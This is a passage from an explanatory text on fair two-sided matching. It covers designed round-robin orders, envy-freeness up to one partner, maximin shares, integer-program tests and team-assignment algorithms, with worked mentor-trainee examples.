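We arrange the trainees in a circle in picking order. Mentor 0 gets the first $d$ trainees, mentor 1 gets the next $d$, and so on around the circle. The order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 is bad because it puts trainees of similar rank next to each other, so some mentors get only strong trainees and others only weak ones.

Freeman and colleagues' solution amounts to seating consecutive trainees $d$ places apart. Some trainee $a$ takes the first seat, trainee $a+1$ takes the seat $d$ places further on, and so on, with trainee 0 following the last trainee. Each trainee is then placed one mentor further along than the previous trainee. This works only if $n$ and $d$ have no common factor greater than 1, since otherwise the steps return to the first seat before every trainee has a seat.

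As a formula, the trainee who picks in turn $p$, counting from 0, is

$$R(p)=a+p\,x^{-1} \pmod n,\qquad x\in\{d,\;n-d\}.$$

"Mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$, and $x^{-1}$ is the number whose product with $x$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. Choosing $x=d$ gives the seating just described, and choosing $x=n-d$ steps around the circle in the other direction. The starting trainee $a$ can be anyone.

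Take $n=5$, $d=2$, $a=3$ and $x=2$. The inverse of 2 modulo 5 is 3, because $2\times3=6$ leaves a remainder of 1. So $R(p)=3+3p$, which gives 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, or 3, 1, 4, 2 and 0 modulo 5. In the first round, trainees 3 and 1 now take mentor 0, trainees 4 and 2 take mentor 1, and trainee 0 takes mentor 2. In the second round, trainee 3 takes the other place with mentor 2, trainees 1 and 4 take mentor 3, and trainees 2 and 0 take mentor 4.

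| Number | This trainee's mentors | This mentor's trainees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| 1 | 0, 3 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 4 | 0, 3 |
| 3 | 0, 2 | 1, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | 0, 2 |

Neither the pair 0, 1 nor the pair 3, 4 appears anywhere, so the matching is SD-DEF1. The two columns also contain the same five pairs, since trainee i's mentors have the same numbers as mentor i + 1's trainees, with mentor 0 following mentor 4.

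### Why the order works

This match between the columns is the core of the proof. The formula for $R(p)$ repeats every $n$ turns, so it covers all $nd$ turns. Mentor $j$ gets the trainees who pick in turns $jd$ to $jd+d-1$. With $x=d$, these are the trainees

$$a+(jd+t)\,d^{-1}\;=\;j+a+t\,d^{-1}\pmod n,\qquad t=0,\dots,d-1.$$

So trainee $i$ and mentor $j$ are partners if $i-j$ belongs to the set $D=\{a+t\,d^{-1}\}$, and not otherwise. In the example, $D=\{1,3\}$.

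Mentor $j$'s bundle is $D$ moved $j$ steps around the circle. Trainee $i$ has the mentors $i-D$, the mirror image of $D$ moved $i$ steps. Since the members of $D$ are evenly spaced, with steps of $d^{-1}$, its mirror image is the same pattern in a different position. For example, the mirror image of $\{1,3\}$ is $\{4,2\}$, which is $\{1,3\}$ moved one step. The mentors' bundles are therefore the trainees' bundles in a different order. Mentor $j$ has the same numbers as trainee $j+2a+1-d^{-1}$, which is $j+4$ in the example, or equivalently $j-1$.

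The trainees' bundles pass the SD-EF1 test because the trainees picked by round robin. The test depends only on which numbers are in the bundles, and both sides prefer lower numbers, so the same bundles also pass for the mentors.

With $x=n-d$, whether $i$ and $j$ are partners depends on $i+j$ instead of $i-j$. Swapping $i$ and $j$ doesn't change the sum, so trainee $k$ and mentor $k$ have identical bundles. For $a=3$, the picking order becomes 3, 0, 2, 4, 1, and $i$ and $j$ are partners when $i+j$ leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 after division by 5.

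The proof also gives a way to check a single pairing without running the procedure. With $x=d$, trainee $i$ and mentor $j$ are partners if dividing $(i-j-a)\,d$ by $n$ leaves a remainder less than $d$.

With seven people on each side, three partners each and $a=0$, Freeman and colleagues found that no other step size $x$ works. For example, $x=2$ gives the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and mentor 0 gets both of the top two trainees.

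### Choosing among the fair matchings

The $n$ values of $a$ and the two values of $x$ always give $2n$ different matchings, so there are ten in the example. All of them satisfy SD-DEF1, but the trainees will prefer some to others. When the trainees pick in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, 0, the one whom every mentor ranks first picks last and gets mentors 2 and 4, the worst bundle of the five.

A lottery is a simple way to settle who goes first. If the organiser fixes $x$ and draws $a$ at random, every trainee has the same probability, $d/n$, of working with any given mentor. Before the draw, nobody on either side prefers anyone else's chances to their own. The resulting matching is SD-DEF1 whatever the draw.

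When people's values differ, it is harder to design a lottery in which nobody envies anyone else's chances and every outcome is EF1. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020) point out in *Best of Both Worlds* that in one-sided division, even randomizing over all round-robin orders can leave some people envying others' chances. They construct a more elaborate lottery that meets both conditions. *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness* (2020) gives a lottery that meets the rank-based versions of both.

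A designer who knows people's values may also care about how good the worst bundle is. Suppose each side values the other's members at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The designed order produces bundles worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, so the worst bundle falls below the maximin share of 5. Each side's bundles are worth 30 in total, so an equal split would give everyone 6. That split is impossible because the only pairs worth 6 are mentors 0 and 4 and mentors 1 and 3, and using each pair twice would leave the fifth person with mentor 2 twice.

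When everybody has two partners and the members of each side share the same values, Freeman and colleagues show how to achieve SD-DEF1 and DMMS together by bundling the best partners with the worst. Here, people 0 and 4 on each side both get the pair 0, 4, and the other three get 1, 2; 1, 3; and 2, 3. These bundles are worth 6, 6, 7, 6 and 5. None of the ten picking orders can produce this matching, because a trainee who picks early enough to get mentor 0 also picks too early in the second round to be left with mentor 4.

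For larger numbers of partners, the guarantee is weaker. If the members of each side share the same values, any complete SD-DEF1 matching gives a trainee with $d^\ell$ mentors at least $1/d^\ell$ of their maximin share. The proof considers just enough of the best mentors to have a place for every trainee. Under SD-EF1, every trainee gets at least one mentor from this group, because otherwise another trainee would have two. However the places are divided, some trainee gets nobody better than the group's lowest-ranked mentor, so their bundle is worth at most $d^\ell$ times as much as that mentor. The maximin share is therefore no higher than that.

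### Common factors and sides of different sizes

If $n$ and $d$ have a greatest common factor $g > 1$, Freeman and colleagues split the problem into smaller ones. They divide each side by rank into $g$ subgroups of $n/g$ people, with the best in the first subgroup. They then run the method on every pair of subgroups from opposite sides, giving each person $d/g$ partners per run. This takes $g^2$ runs and gives everyone $d$ partners in total, spread equally across the other side's subgroups.

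The result is still SD-DEF1 even if the designer chooses a different $a$ and $x$ for every run. Any two trainees get the same number of mentors from each subgroup entirely within the top $t$, so their numbers of top-$t$ mentors can differ only because of the one subgroup that the cutoff divides. The picker in a given position gets the same mentors from this subgroup in every run, so the numbers for trainees from different runs differ by at most one, as they would within a single run.

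With four people on each side and two partners each, $g=2$, and everyone gets one of the top two and one of the bottom two. One possible result is the alternative matching in the earlier example, in which some students took A and D and others took B and C. Another, also SD-DEF1, gives some students A and C and others B and D, but B and D were worth 6 in that example, below the maximin share of 7. Comparing several choices of $a$ can therefore help when values are available.

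The sides can also differ in size if they have the same total number of places, $n^\ell d^\ell=n^r d^r$. For example, if four trainees need three mentors each and six mentors take two trainees each, both sides have twelve places. Adding two dummy trainees whom every mentor ranks last lets the method run with six people on each side and three partners each. Every mentor gets two real trainees and one dummy, and deleting the dummies leaves the desired matching.

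This relies on every mentor getting the same number of dummies. The average is $d^\ell-d^r$, which is a whole number. If one mentor had more than the average, another would have fewer, so their numbers would differ by at least two. Their numbers of real trainees would also differ by at least two, which SD-EF1 rules out. Deleting the dummies removes the same number of last-ranked partners from every mentor, so it creates no new envy.

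If the totals differ, the designer can sometimes lower the limits until they match. For example, 300 trainees who need four mentors each fill 1,200 places, which 50 mentors can share equally by taking 24 each. Seventy mentors cannot share them equally, so some would have 17 trainees and others 18. In such cases the dummy method works only if the side with fewer total places has no more people than the other side. It does not work here because the trainees have fewer total places but far outnumber the mentors. Freeman and colleagues conjecture that an SD-DEF1 matching always exists in this situation too, but have not proved it. They also leave open the case in which people on the same side have different limits.

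### When only one side agrees

Suppose all the trainees rank the mentors in the same order, but each mentor has their own ranking of the trainees. Freeman and colleagues prove that a complete SD-DEF1 matching still exists if the two sides are equally large and everyone has two partners. With three or more partners each, such a matching is not guaranteed to exist.

Their algorithm lets the mentors pick. For an even number of mentors, it has three phases:

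1. The better half of the mentors pick in order, best first. Each takes their favourite trainee among those without a mentor.
2. The other half then pick, again best first. Each takes their favourite among the trainees who have one mentor so far.
3. The lower half pick again, this time worst first. Each chooses their favourite among the trainees who still have no mentor. That trainee goes to the mentor who chose them and also to the upper-half mentor with whom this mentor already shares a trainee.

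As an example, let trainees W, X, Y and Z all rank mentors A, B, C and D in that order.

| Mentor | Ranking of trainees | Trainees received |
|---|---|---|
| A | W, X, Y, Z | W, Z |
| B | W, Y, X, Z | Y, X |
| C | Y, W, Z, X | Y, X |
| D | Y, Z, W, X | W, Z |

In the first phase, A takes W. B also wanted W but takes Y. In the second phase, C takes Y and D is left with W. In the third phase, D picks first and chooses Z over X. A also gets Z because A and D share W. C takes X, and B also gets X because B and C share Y.

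Every trainee gets one mentor from each half, so the matching is SD-EF1 for trainees. Every mentor has the same two trainees as some mentor in the other half, so we only need to compare mentors within the same half.

In the lower half, C picked before D in the second phase, so C likes their own first trainee at least as much as D's and has no envy after ignoring D's second trainee. D picked before C in the third phase, so D likes their own second trainee at least as much as C's and has no envy after ignoring C's first trainee. In the upper half, A picked before B and likes their own first trainee better. X and Z were still available when B picked, so B likes Y better than Z and has no envy after ignoring W.

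Mentor A cannot choose their second trainee and gets Z, their last choice, because D preferred Z to X. SD-EF1 allows this, but a mentor may find it hard to accept. With an odd number of mentors, the algorithm needs extra steps to deal with the one in the middle of the ranking.

### What happens as people disagree more

Freeman and colleagues also compared the designed order with ordinary round robin in simulations. They started from identical rankings on both sides, replaced some with random ones, and counted the people for whom the result was not EF1. They ran 1,000 random cases for each setting, with up to 50 people on each side.

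When even a few of the people picking had random rankings, the designed picking order did about as well as ordinary round robin. The proof depends on knowing whom each person will take at each turn, and one unexpected choice changes who is left for everyone who picks later.

The results were better when all the pickers agreed and only some people on the other side had random rankings. Mentors who still share the common ranking keep the guarantee, since the matching doesn't depend on the other mentors' rankings. If 40 of 50 mentors agree, at most 10 can have envy that breaks EF1. The designed order's advantage over ordinary round robin was small when few mentors agreed and grew substantially as more did, while ordinary round robin barely improved. The number of partners made little difference except when it was very small or very large.

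A designer should therefore let the side whose members have more similar preferences pick. If their preferences are identical, the matching is guaranteed to be SD-EF1 for that side, and using the designed order has no added downside. If their preferences differ, round robin may not even be EF1 for them, because nobody can pick the same partner twice.

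## Testing whether a matching fair to both sides exists

The designed picking order works only when the members of each side share a ranking of the other side. If only one side shares a ranking, there may be no complete SD-DEF1 matching. In some groups, no matching gives everyone a maximin share, even when the members of each side agree on everything. A designer therefore needs to know which guarantees can fail and how to test for them in a particular group.

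### A group with no SD-DEF1 matching

Freeman and colleagues construct a case with 12 trainees and 12 mentors, who have three partners each. All trainees rank the mentors in the order 0 to 11. The mentors fall into three blocks of four, and the members of a block share a ranking:

| Mentors | Favourite trainees, best first |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 to 7 | 0, 1, 4, 5 |
| 8 to 11 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

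The other trainees follow in any order.

Suppose that a complete SD-DEF1 matching exists. Mentors 0 to 3 have 12 places, an average of one per trainee. If a trainee had two of these mentors, another would have none, and a gap of two among the four best mentors violates SD-EF1. So every trainee has exactly one of them. By the same argument for the top eight mentors, every trainee has exactly one of mentors 4 to 7, and therefore exactly one of mentors 8 to 11.

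Trainees 0 to 3 are the first block's four favourites, and each has one mentor there. The block has four mentors, so if one had two of these trainees, another would have none. So each mentor in the block has exactly one of trainees 0 to 3.

Trainee 4 also has a mentor in the first block, Mara, who has exactly one of trainees 0 to 3 as well.

- If the other trainee is 0 or 1, Mara has two of trainees 0, 1 and 4, who are the second block's three favourites. These three trainees have only one mentor each in the second block, so at least one of its four mentors has none of them. That mentor is two behind Mara, which violates SD-EF1.
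- If the other trainee is 2 or 3, Mara has two of trainees 2, 3 and 4, who are the third block's three favourites. By the same count, some mentor in the third block has none of them.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no complete SD-DEF1 matching exists. For any larger number of partners $d$, the construction has $4d$ people on each side and adds blocks of four mentors with arbitrary rankings, which the argument does not use.

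The three-phase algorithm avoids this problem when everyone has two partners. An earlier draft by Freeman and colleagues shows that it is not enough for only the mentors to have two partners. In a similar case with 36 trainees who have three mentors each and 54 mentors who have two trainees each, there is again no SD-DEF1 matching.

### Whether DEF1 is always possible

DEF1 depends only on people's actual values, so a group can have a DEF1 matching even if it has no SD-DEF1 matching. This is the case for the 12 trainees and mentors.

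Suppose mentors in the first block value their four favourites at 1 and everyone else at 0, and mentors in the other two blocks do the same with their three favourites. The proof's steps about mentors use only these values, so they still hold. If every trainee has one mentor from each block, some mentor envies another by more than EF1 allows.

The trainees, however, no longer need one mentor from each block. Suppose they value mentors 0 to 11 at 12, 11, and so on down to 1. Then this matching is DEF1:

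| Trainee | Mentors | Value to the trainee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 7 | 23 |
| 1 | 3, 5, 6 | 22 |
| 2 | 0, 8, 11 | 17 |
| 3 | 1, 9, 10 | 16 |
| 4 and 8 | 0, 4, 8 | 24 |
| 5 and 9 | 1, 5, 9 | 21 |
| 6 and 10 | 2, 6, 10 | 18 |
| 7 and 11 | 3, 7, 11 | 15 |

The worst bundle is worth 15, and no bundle is worth more than 13 without its best mentor, so the matching is EF1 for the trainees. Every mentor has exactly one of trainees 0 to 3, so the mentors in the first block envy nobody. Each mentor in the second block has trainee 0 or 1, and no mentor has more than two of trainees 0, 1 and 4, so ignoring one trainee removes any envy. The same argument works for the third block, with trainees 2 and 3 in place of 0 and 1.

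The matching fails the rank-based test because trainee 0 has three of the top eight mentors and trainee 2 has only one. The difference matters little to trainee 2, because mentor 0 compensates for having fewer of them.

Nobody knows whether every group with additive values has a complete DEF1 matching. Freeman and colleagues left the question open in 2021, and Shah's 2024 slides still list it as open. Searches of papers posted up to November 2026 found neither a proof nor a counterexample, although they could have missed a very recent or AI-assisted result. Freeman and colleagues also found no counterexamples in random simulations, even to SD-DEF1, so cases like Mara's seem rare unless somebody builds them on purpose.

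### Seven trainees and seven mentors

DMMS can fail in a much more ordinary case. Freeman and colleagues give an example with seven people on each side and three partners each, where everyone values the people on the other side at 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. If we name people by their value, mentor 6 is the one every trainee likes best.

The seven mentors are worth 21 and have three places each, so the trainees get 63 in total, or 9 each on average. Nobody's maximin share can be more than 9. It is exactly 9 if some matching gives every trainee 9, and there is only one way to do that, apart from the choice of who gets which bundle:

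1. Mentors 6 and 5 can't be in the same bundle, since they are worth 11 together. So three bundles contain mentor 6, three contain mentor 5, and one contains neither.
2. The bundle with neither has to be 4, 3, 2, because no other three mentors below 5 add up to 9.
3. Mentor 4 can't be with mentor 6 either, so mentor 4's other two places are with mentor 5. Those two bundles are 5, 4, 0.
4. The third bundle with mentor 5 needs 4 more without using mentor 4, so it is 5, 3, 1.
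5. Mentor 0 has one place left, which has to be in the bundle 6, 3, 0. The last two bundles are 6, 2, 1.

Mentors 6 and 2 now share the two trainees with the bundle 6, 2, 1. Their third trainees are different people, since mentor 6's has the bundle 6, 3, 0 and mentor 2's has the bundle 4, 3, 2. No two trainees are worth the same to the mentors, so mentors 6 and 2 get different totals and cannot both get 9. The mentors also average 9, so at least one mentor gets 8 or less.

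So no matching can give everyone more than 8/9 of their share. This one reaches 8/9:

| Person | This trainee's mentors | Total | This mentor's trainees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6, 2, 1 | 9 | 6, 2, 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 5, 4, 0 | 9 | 5, 3, 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 9 | 5, 4, 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 5, 3, 1 | 9 | 4, 3, 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 0 | 9 | 6, 4, 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5, 4, 0 | 9 | 6, 3, 0 | 9 |
| 0 | 6, 2, 1 | 9 | 5, 2, 1 | 8 |

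In one-sided division, people with identical values can always get their maximin shares, because the division one of them would choose works for all of them. Here the trainees and the mentors each have such a division, but the two divisions are different matchings.

The loss in this example is small, and Freeman and colleagues do not rule out that everyone can always have a large fraction of their share. The matching in the table is also DEF1, so a group can have a DEF1 matching without having a DMMS one. Conversely, a DMMS matching need not be DEF1. Suppose ten trainees have three mentors each, and each of the ten mentors takes three trainees. Three mentors are worth 2, the others are worth 1, and the mentors are indifferent among trainees. The three good mentors have only nine places, so at least one trainee gets a total of 3, and every complete matching is DMMS. One such matching gives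 all three good mentors to the same three trainees. Their bundles are worth 6, or 4 without one mentor, while the other trainees' bundles are worth 3, so the matching is not DEF1.

Freeman and colleagues also propose a weaker share, which everyone can have if the people on each side share the same values and all have the same number of partners. Each person imagines dividing the other side into groups of at most $d$ people, with nobody in more than one group, and receiving the worst group. In the seven-by-seven case, the best division is 6 + 1 + 0, 5 + 2, and 4 + 3, so the weaker share is 7. The designer divides both sides this way and matches everyone in each trainee group with everyone in the corresponding mentor group. This leaves four people on each side with one free place. The designer fills these places by matching the trainees in the second group with the mentors in the third, and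 vice versa, and everyone ends up with at least 7.

### What fairness by ranking can cost

As shown earlier, when the members of each side value potential partners identically, any complete SD-DEF1 matching gives people with $d$ partners at least $1/d$ of their maximin share. This guarantee is weak when $d$ is large, and Freeman and colleagues show that it can't be improved much.

They consider a group where $n$ is a multiple of $d$ and at least $d^2$. With $d=10$ and $n=100$, for example, the trainees value nine star mentors at 11 each, ten decent mentors at 1 each, and the other 81 at nothing. The stars have 90 places in total. If 90 trainees each get one star and the other ten each get all ten decent mentors, every trainee gets at least 10, so the maximin share is 10.

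The 19 useful mentors have 190 places for 100 trainees, so some trainee gets at most one useful mentor. SD-EF1 then allows no trainee more than two. At least ten trainees get no star mentor, so their matches are worth at most 2 to them, a fifth of their share.

A looser version of the guarantee, SD-DEF$c$, allows gaps of up to $c$ partners instead of one. In the same example, trainees without a star could then have up to $c+1$ decent mentors. In general, Freeman and colleagues prove that for every $d$ there are groups in which no SD-DEF$c$ matching gives everyone

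$$\frac{c+2}{d}$$

of their maximin share. For $c=1$ and $d=3$ this fraction is 1, so the method that combines SD-DEF1 and DMMS for people with two partners can't extend to three.

This drawback comes from judging fairness by rankings alone. Under the example's actual values, the matching that gives everyone their share is also EF1 for the trainees. A trainee with ten decent mentors has a total value of 10, while a trainee with a star has nothing of value once the star is ignored. Designers who can find out people's values, even roughly, should therefore aim for DEF1 and DMMS before settling for SD-DEF1.

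### Testing a particular group

No general theorem settles whether a matching fair to both sides exists for most real groups, but a designer can test a particular group with an integer program, a list of linear conditions on variables that must be whole numbers. The variables here are the entries $M(i,j)$ of the matching table. Standard software either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that none exist.

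The first step is to compute the shares. For trainee $i$, the program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & z\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_j M(i',j)\,u^\ell_i(j)\ \ge\ z &&\text{for every trainee } i',\\
& \textstyle\sum_j M(i',j)=d^\ell &&\text{for every trainee } i',\\
& \textstyle\sum_{i'} M(i',j)=d^r &&\text{for every mentor } j,\\
& M(i',j)\in\{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first condition requires trainee $i$ to value every bundle at $z$ or more, and the largest possible $z$ is $\mathrm{MMS}^\ell_i$. If all trainees have the same values, one run is enough for the whole side; otherwise each trainee needs a separate run. The two sums apply when both sides have the same total number of places. If one side has more, its equalities become upper limits.

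The second step is to look for a single matching that satisfies the same conditions on partners and whichever fairness conditions the designer wants. To guarantee the trainees their shares, the condition is

$$\sum_j M(i,j)\,u^\ell_i(j)\ \ge\ \mathrm{MMS}^\ell_i\qquad\text{for every trainee } i.$$

To guarantee SD-EF1 for the mentors, where $\sigma_j(k)$ is mentor $j$'s $k$-th choice, it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t}M(\sigma_j(k),j)\ \ge\ \sum_{k=1}^{t}M(\sigma_j(k),j')-1\qquad\text{for all mentors } j\ne j' \text{ and every } t.$$

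Freeman and colleagues use these two types of condition. Plain EF1 takes one more step, because the partner to ignore depends on the matching. For every two trainees $i$ and $i'$, the designer can add variables $y_{ii'}(j)$ between 0 and $M(i',j)$ that add up to at most 1, and require

$$\sum_j M(i,j)\,u^\ell_i(j)\ \ge\ \sum_j \big(M(i',j)-y_{ii'}(j)\big)\,u^\ell_i(j).$$

The variables $y_{ii'}$ select which of the other trainee's mentors $i$ ignores. They can be fractional, since putting the full weight on the mentor whom $i$ values most always helps at least as much as splitting it.

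If the program has no solution, no matching in this group satisfies the conditions. The designer can then multiply all the shares by a number $\alpha$ and find the largest $\alpha$ for which the program has a solution. In the seven-by-seven case, the largest $\alpha$ is 8/9.

Freeman and colleagues used this approach on a case with 11 people on each side, three partners each, and values from 10 down to 0. The solver found that no matching is SD-EF1 for one side and also gives the other side its maximin shares, a conflict that is difficult to see by hand. The two sides are identical, so it doesn't matter which side gets which guarantee. In the seven-by-seven case this combination is possible, because the matching in the table is SD-EF1 for both sides and gives all the trainees their full share.

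The integer program grows quickly with the number of people $n$ on each side. SD-EF1 needs $n^2(n-1)$ conditions per side, which is 1,210 for 11 people and 122,500 for 50. EF1 needs the same number of extra variables. Integer programs can also take very long to solve in the worst case, so for a large group it makes sense to try a fast procedure first, such as the designed order, and check whether its result satisfies the conditions.

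When all trainees have the same values, a designer can get EF1 for them without the extra variables. Among the matchings that give every trainee their share, the designer picks one with as few trainees as possible exactly at the share. Suppose a trainee exactly at the share still had envy that broke EF1. That trainee could swap one of their mentors for a better one of the envied trainee's mentors. The envied trainee would stay above the share, since their other mentors alone were worth more than that. Fewer trainees would then be exactly at the share, which contradicts the choice of matching. Freeman and colleagues show that it isn't always possible to do this for both sides in the same matching.

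### How often fair matchings exist

Worst cases are a poor guide to typical groups, so Freeman and colleagues also ran simulations with three to eight people per side, trying every possible number of partners per person smaller than the size of a side. For each combination, they generated 500 random cases, drawing each person's value for each potential partner from the whole numbers 0 to 20. They compared groups where both sides have preferences with groups where only one side has preferences and must be treated fairly.

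| Guarantee | One side has preferences | Both sides have preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Exact envy-freeness | Possible in at least 92.6% of cases | Possible in at most 7.6% of cases |
| Full maximin share | Possible in every case | Possible in at least 92.6% of cases |

The figures for envy-freeness cover groups of at least six people per side, where everyone has at least two partners and at least two people on the other side they are not matched with. They concern exact envy-freeness, where no partner is ignored, so they are not evidence against DEF1. But given these figures, a designer should not promise both sides that nobody will envy anyone.

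Freeman and colleagues add that in the few cases without a DMMS matching, some matching still gave everyone 99% of their share. This is hard to believe as stated, because all the values are whole numbers. A person whose share is below 100 and who gets at least 99% of it must get all of it, and shares rarely reach 100 in groups this small, so such a matching would usually be a DMMS matching. The 92.6% doesn't depend on this figure.

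The random values also make the task easier than it often is in practice, because they give people unrelated tastes. In a real scheme, many trainees want the same few mentors. The seven-by-seven case, in which people agree completely, has no DMMS matching, and a random sample would almost never include it.

### Splitting time between partners

If no fixed matching is fair, a designer might let people divide their time. In a fractional matching, $M(i,j)$ can be any number between 0 and 1, and each person's fractions add up to 1. A trainee could spend half the week with one mentor and half with another. The fractions can also be the chances of getting each partner in a lottery.

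Exact envy-freeness is then easy to achieve, since everyone can spend the same time with everyone. But that may waste opportunities for better matches, so a designer would also want the matching to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other matching makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

When only one side has preferences, both properties can always hold together. Hylland and Zeckhauser showed in 1979 how to achieve this with an artificial market. Everyone receives the same amount of pretend money, each item has a price, and people buy the best mix of fractions of items they can afford. At the right prices, the fractions sold of each item add up to exactly one. Nobody envies anyone, because everybody could have bought what anyone else bought.

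Tröbst (2023) proves in *Two-Sided Matching Markets* that a matching fair to both sides may not exist when both sides have preferences. An example with three people on each side shows why. Trainees Ines and Jon want to work only with mentor A, and trainee Kim has no preference. Mentor A likes working with Ines and Kim equally and gets no value from working with Jon. Mentors B and C have no preference.

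Jon must not envy Ines or Kim, so he needs at least as much of A's time as either of them, which means at least a third. A must not envy B or C, so A needs at least as much of Ines's and Kim's combined time as B or C gets. Ines and Kim have two units of time between them, so A needs at least two thirds of a unit, which leaves at most a third for Jon. So Jon, Ines and Kim each get exactly a third of A's time.

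That wastes Kim's third. If Kim gave it to Ines in exchange for time with B and C, Ines would be better off and nobody would be worse off, since A likes Ines just as much as Kim. But Jon would then envy Ines, and he cannot have a larger share without making A envy B or C. So no matching in this group is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal.

The values in this case are all 0 or 1, and they are asymmetric, since Jon wants A but A does not want Jon. According to Shah's slides, counterexamples also exist with symmetric values, where two people always value each other equally, if the values can be 0, 1 or 2. The slides list the symmetric case with only 0 and 1 as open. Tröbst derives a similar impossibility for markets without two sides, such as pairing roommates.

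## Assigning people to teams, courses and papers

Most of the guarantees so far suit settings where everyone has several partners. But often each person on one side takes only one place, such as when a player joins one team, a doctor one hospital, or a teaching assistant one course. EF1 is then meaningful only for the teams, hospitals and courses, and fairness to the players, doctors and assistants has to be based on their preferences or their claims to a place.

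### Fair teams and willing players

In 2022, Igarashi and colleagues studied what a sports league can guarantee its players while keeping the assignment EF1 for the teams. They call an assignment balanced if team sizes differ by at most one, and swap stable if no two players can trade teams in a way that helps at least one of the four parties (the two players and their teams) and harms none.

If an organiser runs an ordinary draft and then allows such swaps until none remain, the result may no longer be EF1. Suppose three teams take two players each, and each player has a favourite team and is indifferent between the other two.

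| Players | Favourite team | Value to Red and Blue | Value to Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Red | 0 | 1 |
| C, D | Blue | 0 | 0 |
| E, F | Green | 0 | 0 |

If Red has A and C, Blue has B and D, and Green has E and F, the assignment is EF1, because Green values only one player on each of the other teams. If B and C then swap teams, both players get their favourite team, and Red and Blue are no worse off. But Red now has A and B, and Green envies Red even after ignoring one of them, so the assignment is no longer EF1.

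Igarashi and colleagues avoid this by postponing the choice of players. Their algorithm runs round robin but records only the value each team gets at each turn. Among the assignments that give every team those values, it then chooses one that minimises the sum of the ranks that players give their teams. EF1 depends only on the values, so the final choice preserves it.

In the example, Green gets a value of 1 at both of its turns, so it must have A and B. Blue gets C and D, and Red gets E and F, which leaves only two of the six players on their favourite team. Giving Red A and E, Blue C and D, and Green B and F would also be EF1, balanced and swap stable, and would put four players on their favourite team. The algorithm deals with the teams' interests first and uses the players' preferences only to choose among the options that remain.

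The table lists which combinations are always possible when no team values a player negatively. "Fast" means the running time grows only polynomially with the number of people.

| Combination | Always possible? |
|---|---|
| EF1, balance and swap stability | Yes, with a fast method |
| EF1, swap stability and individual stability | Yes, with a fast method |
| Balance and individual stability | No |
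| EF1 and Pareto optimality | Yes, but with fast methods only for special cases |
| EF1 and Pareto optimality for the players alone | No |
| EF1 and no justified envy | No |

Individual stability means that no player can move to another team in a way that helps the player and harms neither team. It conflicts with balance if, for example, two players both prefer team 1 to team 2 and only team 1 values them, because both must then be on team 1. To get individual stability without balance, the algorithm adds many dummy players who are worth nothing to any team. Moving to another team is then the same as swapping with a dummy, so swap stability implies individual stability.

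A swap-stable assignment can sometimes still be improved by moving more than two players at once. Suppose two teams both value eight players at 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The players worth 4 or 1 prefer team 1, and those worth 3 or 2 prefer team 2. The algorithm gives each team one player of each value, so each team's total is 10 and four players are on the team they prefer. Putting all eight on the team they prefer would also give each team a total of 10.

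An assignment that is both EF1 and Pareto-optimal for everyone always exists. Maximising the product of the teams' values gives an EF1 assignment, as in one-sided division. Any change that helps somebody and harms nobody keeps this product at its maximum, so some assignment with the maximum product is also Pareto-optimal. Igarashi and colleagues give fast methods for two teams and for teams that value every player at 0 or 1.

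### When players have a claim to a place

EF1 for the teams can rule out every assignment without justified envy, as the earlier example with two teams and four players showed. Igarashi and colleagues found that this can happen even if each team may ignore any fixed number of players instead of one.

With many teams, deciding whether a given group of players has an assignment with both properties is NP-complete, so there is no fast method unless P = NP. With two teams there is a fast test, and if both teams value players identically, such an assignment always exists. We can find one by lining up the players who prefer team 1 from most to least valuable, followed by those who prefer team 2 from least to most valuable, then cutting the line and giving team 1 the left part and team 2 the rest. Any player who prefers team 1 but ends up on team 2 is worth no more than any player on team 1, so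 that player's envy is not justified. The same holds for players who prefer team 2.

To make the result EF1, we choose the cut by moving from left to right and stopping at the first player with whom the left part is worth at least as much as the rest of the line. We add this player to whichever part is worth less without them. That part is then worth at least as much as the other, and the other team has no envy once it ignores this player.

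### A procedure that combines deferred acceptance and round robin

The 2025 algorithm by Igarashi and colleagues avoids this conflict by using team-justified EF1, under which a team disregards players who strictly prefer the team they are on. The algorithm needs only rankings, which may include ties, and works as follows:

1. Divide the places into slots so that team sizes differ by at most one. Order the slots as in round robin, with every team's first slot before any team's second slot.
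2. Make each participant eligible for their favourite team, or teams if several tie.
3. Match slots with eligible participants. Make the first slot's participant as good as possible for its team, then the second slot's without harming the first, and so on. Any participant is better than an empty slot. If several matchings are equally good for all the slots, choose the one that participant 1 likes best, then participant 2, and so on.
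4. If anyone has no slot, make them eligible for their next favourite team or teams as well, and repeat step 3.

In an example from the paper, three teams have two slots each. The Red team ranks participants 3 and 4 above the other four, whom it likes equally. Blue and Green like all six participants equally.

| Participants | Ranking of teams |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Red and Blue tied, then Green |
| 3, 4 | Blue, Green, Red |
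| 5, 6 | Blue, Red, Green |

At first, only participants 1 and 2 are eligible for Red, so they fill its slots. The other four are eligible only for Blue, which ranks them equally. Ties go to the lower-numbered participants, so Blue gets 3 and 4. Participants 5 and 6 then become eligible for Red, but Red ranks them no higher than 1 and 2, so nothing changes. Finally, they become eligible for Green and fill its slots.

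Red would rather have Blue's two participants, but both participants prefer Blue. Participants 5 and 6 would rather be on either of the other teams, but neither team prefers them to its current members. They end up on their least favourite team partly because of their numbers, so an organiser should assign the numbers at random.

If all participants are indifferent among the teams, everyone is eligible for every team from the start and the procedure is round robin. If nobody's preferences have ties, it gives the same result as deferred acceptance with the participants proposing, because becoming eligible for the next team amounts to proposing to it.

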